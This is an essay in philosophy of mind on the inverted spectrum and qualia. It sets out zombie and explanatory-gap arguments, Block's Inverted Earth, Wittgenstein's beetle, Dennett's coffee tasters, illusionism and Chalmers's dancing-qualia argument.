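A philosopher's zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. It praises the smell of coffee and complains about its headaches, but there is nothing it is like to be the zombie. Ben can use this idea against physicalism without knowing anything about other people's experiences:

1. Ben has experiences.
2. He can conceive, without contradiction, of a physical duplicate of himself that has none.
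3. If he can conceive of such a duplicate, it is possible.
4. If it is possible, his experiences are something over and above his physical makeup.
5. So physicalism is false.

Many physicalists reject step 3, because something can be conceivable and still impossible, like gold with the atomic number 78. But discoveries about how people vary don't affect any of the steps. Even if tomatoes looked different to each person on Earth, Ben would still have his own experience of them, and he could still try to conceive of a duplicate without it.

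Joseph Levine's argument for an "explanatory gap" between the brain and experience depends almost as little on what other people experience. Suppose neuroscientists know exactly what happens in Ben's brain when he looks at an apple and when he looks at a cucumber. Levine observed that we can just as easily imagine the two processes swapped, with the cucumber process producing the experience Ben has of apples. So a description of the apple process doesn't explain why apples look to him as they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument only needs such a swap to be imaginable. Levine, who is a physicalist, thinks the swap is impossible.

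Researchers can sometimes explain why people's experiences differ, but those explanations don't narrow Levine's explanatory gap. Genes for smell receptors explain why cilantro tastes soapy to some people and not to others, but not why signals from those receptors produce a soapy taste rather than, say, a lemony one, which is the kind of question Levine was asking.

### Arguments that compare people

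Other arguments compare one person's experience with another's. Most of them require only that a difference be possible, but a few require that people actually be alike:

| Conclusion | What the argument requires | What real differences between people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism is false (zombies) | One's own experience and a possible duplicate without it | Nothing |
| There is an explanatory gap | An inversion that we can imagine | Very little |
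| Functionalism is false | A possible inversion between functional duplicates | Some reason to think experience can vary, but no example |
| Representationalism is false | A possible difference in experience in which neither person misperceives | Candidates for a real example, such as pure green |
| Nobody knows what others' experiences are like | A difference that the evidence doesn't rule out | A reason to take the doubt seriously |
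| Someone else feels what I would feel | Actual likeness | Counterexamples |

Known differences in experience change the argument that nobody knows what other people's experiences are like. In the traditional version, Ben has to rule out an inverted spectrum without any idea of how likely one is. If he instead assumes that a stranger can picture a turquoise jacket, he may be wrong, but he can use surveys of aphantasia to estimate how often such an assumption is wrong.

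Arguments that ascribe a particular feeling to someone else are weakened most if people's experiences differ. Dennett gives an example of how tempting these arguments are. He sees someone eagerly eating cauliflower, whose smell makes him slightly sick, and thinks it must taste different to that person. He is assuming that anyone who tasted what he tastes would dislike it too. A doctor makes a similar assumption when she tells a patient how a kidney stone will feel because she has had one herself. Such inferences get riskier as the feeling gets more specific. The doctor can be fairly sure that the patient will be in pain, but much less sure that it will be the same kind of pain as hers.

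When Mary, the scientist who grows up in a black-and-white room, first sees a tomato, she learns what seeing red is like for her. If the knowledge argument claims only that, it doesn't matter how much people's experiences vary. But if it also claims that she learns what other people had been experiencing, their experience of red has to be like hers.

### The detection dilemma

Anyone who uses real people as evidence against functionalism faces a dilemma. If we can detect that two people's experiences differ, something they say, do or think must have revealed the difference, so their experiences also differ in functional role, as a functionalist would expect. If we can't detect any difference, we have no evidence that there is one.

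The differences so far, from Anna's red A to aphantasics' pupil responses, are all detectable, so none shows that qualia can vary independently of function.

The dilemma doesn't affect the argument against representationalism, which allows the two people to behave differently as long as neither is misperceiving. In *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, Block also holds that an argument for qualia from spectrum inversion doesn't require the inversion to be undetectable in behavior. But by "qualia" he means qualities of experience that ordinary language can't fully capture, and a functionalist could accept that these exist.

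One could resist the dilemma by asking whether the functional difference is large enough to account for the difference in experience. Suppose the only sign of Carl's inversion were that he chose a slightly lighter chip than Ben as the best red. If a functionalist accepted the inversion, they would have to say that a complete swap of red and green amounted to a small disagreement about lightness, which is hard to believe. But the functionalist can deny the swap and say that Carl's red is only a little lighter than Ben's, which would explain his choice equally well.

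Brain scans might provide evidence where behavior doesn't. If cucumbers produced the same pattern of activity in Carl's V4 that tomatoes produce in Ben's, the principle that like causes have like effects would suggest that Carl's colors were inverted. Block describes a functionalist reply, which he credits to Gilbert Harman. According to this reply, Ben's brain when he sees a tomato can't be in the same overall state as Carl's when he sees a cucumber, because Ben's state makes him say "red" and group what he sees with blood, while Carl's makes him say "green" and group it with grass. If an experience depends on the overall state, Ben's and Carl's brains produce the same experience of tomatoes in two different ways.

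Block thinks the defender of inverted spectra has no good answer to this reply. The defender can point out that the pattern in V4 is what changes when Ben looks from a tomato to a cucumber. But the rest of Ben's brain works the same way throughout, whereas Carl's works differently. And philosophers who emphasize the explanatory gap can't insist that V4 is the part that matters, since they think nothing we know about the brain explains experience. Block seems right about this, although the reply doesn't show that the functionalist is correct either. We can't apply the principle about like causes until we know which causes count.

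### Inversion within one person's life

A third option is to compare one person's experiences at two different times. Wittgenstein imagined someone who announces that today everything red looks blue to him and everything blue looks red, and who remarks on how cold the glowing coals look. Wittgenstein thought we would be inclined to believe him, since he had always used the words as we do. Shoemaker (2010), in *Intrasubjective/intersubjective*, describes how a change like this can naturally lead to the view that two people's color experiences could be inverted relative to each other.

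Block divides the story into four stages. Suppose that it happens to Ben:

1. He has normal color vision.
2. A surgeon puts devices in his visual system that swap red with green and blue with yellow. Tomatoes look to him the way cucumbers used to, and he says so.
3. He adapts. He calls tomatoes "red" without having to think about it, but he remembers that they used to look different.
4. He develops amnesia about the time before the operation.

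By stage 4, Ben talks about colors and responds to them just as he would if he had only lost his memory. Yet tomatoes supposedly still look to him the way cucumbers once did. The story avoids the dilemma because Ben describes the inversion at stages 2 and 3, before the evidence disappears. If he could end up like this in middle age, someone else could presumably have been like this from birth.

Dennett doubts that Ben's memory can provide this evidence. He imagines one operation in which a surgeon crosses the signals in Ben's optic nerve, which inverts his qualia. In a second operation, the surgeon leaves those signals alone and reverses the links the brain uses to compare present colors with remembered ones. After either operation, Ben would say that the grass had turned red. He couldn't tell from how things seemed to him whether his experiences had changed or only his reactions to them.

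So memory may be no better for comparing experiences than a cable between two people. Dennett imagines a machine that feeds one person's visual experience into another's brain. The receiver reports a yellow sky, then a blue one after the technician turns the plug around. We can't tell which way the plug should go unless we assume that the two people's experiences matched to begin with.

Ben has more evidence than the technician, because someone can check the records of which operation he had. Without those records, his memory would still be some evidence, as M.X.'s memory was after he lost his mental images as an adult. It would be unreasonable to dismiss M.X.'s report merely because a surgeon could in principle have tampered with his memory.

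Block considers stage 3 the most vulnerable. As Ben adapts, his reactions to red things return to normal, and a functionalist can doubt that his experience of them stays inverted. The evidence from real cases of adaptation is mixed, since the tints of Kohler's goggles fade for the wearer but synesthetes' colors don't fade. Nobody has tried the experiment with red and green, and if someone did, we would again have to decide whether to trust the person's memory.

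Block devised another story, Inverted Earth, to avoid relying on adaptation or amnesia. On this planet, everything has the complementary color of its counterpart on Earth, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. Color words are inverted too, so the inhabitants call their yellow sky "blue". Kidnappers drug Ben, put color-inverting lenses in his eyes and take him there. The lenses cancel the color difference, so he notices nothing unusual when he wakes up. Block argues that after about fifty years there, Ben's word "blue" means yellow, as it does for everyone else on the planet. His experience of the sky still has the same quale as it did on Earth, but its functional role has changed, because yellow things now cause it and it guides his behavior toward yellow things.

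This is a problem for functionalists who include things in the outside world in an experience's role. Other functionalists count only what happens inside the body, and very little has changed inside Ben. Block asks them which internal effects make an experience one of red rather than green. They might cite beliefs, such as the belief that blood is red. In reply, Block imagines a person who grows up in a room where a computer changes the color of everything at least every ten seconds. She could see colors without lasting beliefs about which things are red. But she could still judge which of two colors was more like orange, so her experiences of red and green might differ in role unless her color space were perfectly symmetrical.

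### Wittgenstein's beetle

Wittgenstein was willing to say that one man's colors had changed overnight, but he was much more suspicious of differences that could never show. He asked readers to suppose that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might all contain different things, and some might be empty. If people still have a use for the word "beetle", it can't be as a name for what is in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

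He also discussed the idea that "one section of mankind has one sensation of red and another section another". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have thought that two people's color experiences could not be inverted relative to each other without the difference ever showing in behavior, arguably because nobody could verify such an inversion.

A philosopher who believes in qualia can accept much of what Wittgenstein says about words. Gottlob Frege thought that when we call snow white, we usually mean an objective quality of the snow and not a sensation, which we can't know others share. If so, Ben and Carl mean the same thing by "red" however tomatoes look to each of them. But this doesn't show that the boxes are empty or that their contents don't matter. Anna's box contains a red that makes her say things about the letter A that Ben wouldn't say, and contents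 that affect what people say don't cancel out.

That answer works only for differences that have effects. For a difference that has none, the realist has to argue that a claim can be true even if nobody could verify it, which most philosophers now accept in general. In *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, Block also tries to persuade Wittgenstein's followers on their own terms. He calls the case of the man who sees red things as blue today "innocuous" and an inversion that ordinary language can't fully capture "dangerous", and he argues that anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second.

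Ma (2021), in *The Inverted Spectrum, Qualia, and Wittgenstein's Grammatical Analysis*, replies that Block begs the question. This charge has some merit. Wittgenstein believed the man because of what the man said and did, such as calling the coals cold. Once the man speaks and acts normally again, a follower of Wittgenstein will say that the inversion is over, and Block can't assume that it continues.

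The beetle also raises a problem about naming qualia. Suppose philosophers introduce the word "R" for the quale that people's experiences have when they look at ripe tomatoes. In a community where half the people had inverted color experiences, there would be no single quale for "R" to name. One might argue that "R" doesn't name a quale in our community either, since we would use the word exactly as they would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts this, because those who introduced the word assumed that people's experiences of tomatoes are mostly alike. If that assumption is true of us, "R" may name a quale here, even if it would not in the other community.

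This reply's assumption may well be true for red in general. But it is probably false for an exact shade, if Jack and Jill choose different pure greens because the light looks different to them. In that case, "what it is like to see light of 505 nanometers" would not name one quale that people with normal color vision share.

### Dennett's coffee tasters

Dennett's attack concerns what people can know about their own qualia. In his story, two men named Chase and Sanborn taste coffee for Maxwell House. Both loved the coffee when they started the job, and neither likes it now. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as it did six years ago, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says he would still love the old taste, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or another part of his tasting machinery, so the coffee no longer tastes that way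 to him.

Either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed for Chase too slowly for him to notice. Sanborn's standards may have risen, and he may misremember how the coffee used to taste, much as people who revisit their old school are surprised by how small the desks are.

Dennett allows that tests could help in extreme cases. If Chase couldn't recognize a coffee he had tasted a few minutes earlier, we would have little reason to trust his comparison across six years. Researchers might also find a fault in the nerves leading from Sanborn's tongue. But what a taster does always depends on both the taste and his reaction to it, so behavior can't show exactly how much each has changed. Introspection can't show this either, because Chase's opinion about the taste is one of his reactions to it. Dennett concludes that people don't have the direct knowledge of their qualia that philosophers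 have traditionally claimed for them.

Dennett then supposes that a surgeon crosses the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. In time Chase adapts completely and calls sugar sweet again. Sugar may taste as it did before the operation, or it may still taste salty and his memory of sweetness may have changed to match. Dennett argues that even a complete account of Chase's nervous system wouldn't settle this, because we couldn't tell from it whether the quale occurs before or after the brain compares the taste with memory.

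The first part of this attack doesn't affect Block's view, because he never claimed that people know their own qualia infallibly. He thinks Chase and Sanborn are in much the same position as two people who disagree about whether a room has got colder or they have become more sensitive to cold. They may need a thermometer to settle the question, but their disagreement doesn't show that the room has no temperature.

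Dennett can reply that a thermometer measures something we have identified independently, whereas nobody has found a physical marker for the quale. He also doubts that we can separate a taste from a person's reactions to it. When Chase tells his wife that he no longer likes the taste of coffee, she says that adding the dislike changes the experience. She may be right about coffee, but some cases can be clear even if there is no sharp line between taste and reaction. People who say cilantro tastes of soap seem to differ from others in what they taste and not only in how they judge it, and the difference in smell receptors supports this. It is less clear whether Jack and Jill see pure green differently or only classify it differently, so their case is closer to Chase's.

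### Illusionism

Illusionists hold that experiences only seem to have the phenomenal properties philosophers have believed in. SelfAwarePatterns' *Illusionism and functionalism* (2024), a blog essay, connects this view with the inverted spectrum and zombies. The inverted spectrum is tempting because our color experiences seem private and impossible to describe, and the zombie argument works only if nobody could observe or deduce whether qualia are present. But the person who has the qualia is supposed to know about them, and if qualia have no effects that anyone else could detect, it is hard to see how even that person could know. According to the essay, Chalmers holds that people's access to their own qualia is special and not causal. Illusionists find it more plausible to explain why people believe they have such properties than to accept this kind of access.

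A realist can answer that the idea of an illusion makes sense only if something appears to someone. A straight stick looks bent in water, so we can separate how it looks from how it is. But qualia in the thin sense *are* the ways things look. If it seems to Anna that she sees red, the realist says, then her experience has a reddish character whether or not anything red is there.

Illusionists reply that "seems" here means only that Anna's brain leads her to judge that her experience has a certain character. The realist finds this incredible, and the illusionist thinks this reaction is part of the illusion. Neither can persuade the other by appealing to experience, because they disagree about what there is to appeal to. The realist does have the stronger argument about ordinary language, since Anna's remark that the A looks red doesn't commit her to anything private or non-causal.

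The findings about synesthesia and aphantasia aren't evidence for or against illusionism. An illusionist can accept that a letter affects Anna's pupils and judgments in ways it doesn't affect Ben's, and would say that they have different illusions. But if illusionism is true, zombies and undetectable inversions don't count against functionalism, because there are no extra properties for a zombie to lack or for two people to have reversed.

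### Dancing qualia

David Chalmers is the best-known defender of the zombie argument, but he also thinks any functional duplicate of Ben would in fact have the same experiences as Ben. He defends this as a law of nature in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). The two views are consistent because duplicates could still differ in experience in worlds with different laws, as Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

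Chalmers uses "functional duplicate" to mean a system whose parts affect one another in the same pattern as the parts of Ben's brain, in enough detail to determine everything Ben would do. The parts can be silicon chips. Block had objected that the population of China could in principle be organized like a brain, and that it would be bizarre if this produced a conscious mind. Chalmers answers that a hundred billion neurons do produce one, which seems just as bizarre.

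Chalmers's first argument is against duplicates without experience. Suppose surgeons replace Ben's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and the resulting all-silicon Ben has no experiences. It would be very strange if replacing a single neuron made the difference between a rich inner life and none, so his experiences must fade gradually. Halfway through, he would talk about the bright red shirts at a basketball game while experiencing only a pale pink. He would be rational yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, which Chalmers finds very implausible.

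This doesn't work against inversion. If the all-silicon Ben saw blue where Ben sees red, the halfway versions might just see something in between, and there would be nothing odd about that. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument, which goes like this:

1. Assume that Ben sees an apple as red and that his silicon duplicate sees it as blue.
2. Replace Ben's brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one of these ten steps must change the experience by a noticeable amount.
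3. Take the two versions of Ben on either side of that step. They differ in only a tenth of the brain, where one has neurons and the other has chips.
4. Put a copy of those chips into the head of the version with neurons, as a backup, and add a switch that determines which of the two circuits is connected to the rest of the brain.
5. Flip the switch back and forth while Ben looks at the apple. Its color should change each time, perhaps from red to blue and back again.
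6. But the chips do exactly what the neurons did, so Ben doesn't react or form any new belief. His qualia "dance" before his eyes while he pays full attention, and he notices nothing.
7. It is extremely implausible that this could happen, so the assumption in step 1 is probably false.

Chalmers admits that the argument can't rule out a very mild inversion, such as one between two similar shades of dark red, because each step might then be too small to notice. It also can't rule out that experience depends on a system's speed or its distant past, though he thinks it would be arbitrary for experience to depend on these things when it doesn't depend on what the system is made of.

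Step 7 is the most controversial. Noticing a change involves forming a belief about it, and the chips guarantee that Ben's beliefs will be the same whichever way the switch is set. He would say that nothing had happened even if his experience had changed completely. Chalmers concedes that the experiment would be pointless, because we already know what the subject would report. So Ben's failure to notice won't persuade someone who thinks that silicon might alter experience without altering behavior. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima also reject the argument and accuse Chalmers of equivocation.

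Chalmers argues that his opponents have to accept a drastic separation between what people experience and what they believe about it, though he doesn't claim to have a proof. He adds that the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same job. If qualia depended on more than function, ours might be "dancing" right now, changing without our noticing. We dismiss this only because we assume that we would notice a large change in our own experience, and his opponents have given up that assumption.

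The first of these points is strong. The second is less convincing, because someone who thinks that qualia depend on biology needn't think that they depend on every molecule. A candle flame remains a flame even though its gas is constantly replaced, but an electric bulb that flickers in the same way isn't a flame. Block is in a more awkward position than most, however, because he thinks that Ben's experience stays the same on Inverted Earth partly because Ben notices no difference when he wakes up there. If that is good evidence, Block needs to explain why failing to notice a difference isn't good evidence when someone flips the switch. He could say that on Inverted Earth Ben's brain is also in the same state as before, whereas flipping the switch replaces part of the brain.

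Even if Chalmers is right, Ben can't conclude that tomatoes look to Kate as they look to him, because no two people are functional duplicates in Chalmers's sense. Their neurons are connected differently, and they have different memories and habits. But Ben could conclude that any noticeable difference between his experience and Kate's comes with a difference in how their brains are organized. Researchers who could examine both brains in enough detail could find that difference in organization, even if no behavioral test had revealed it.
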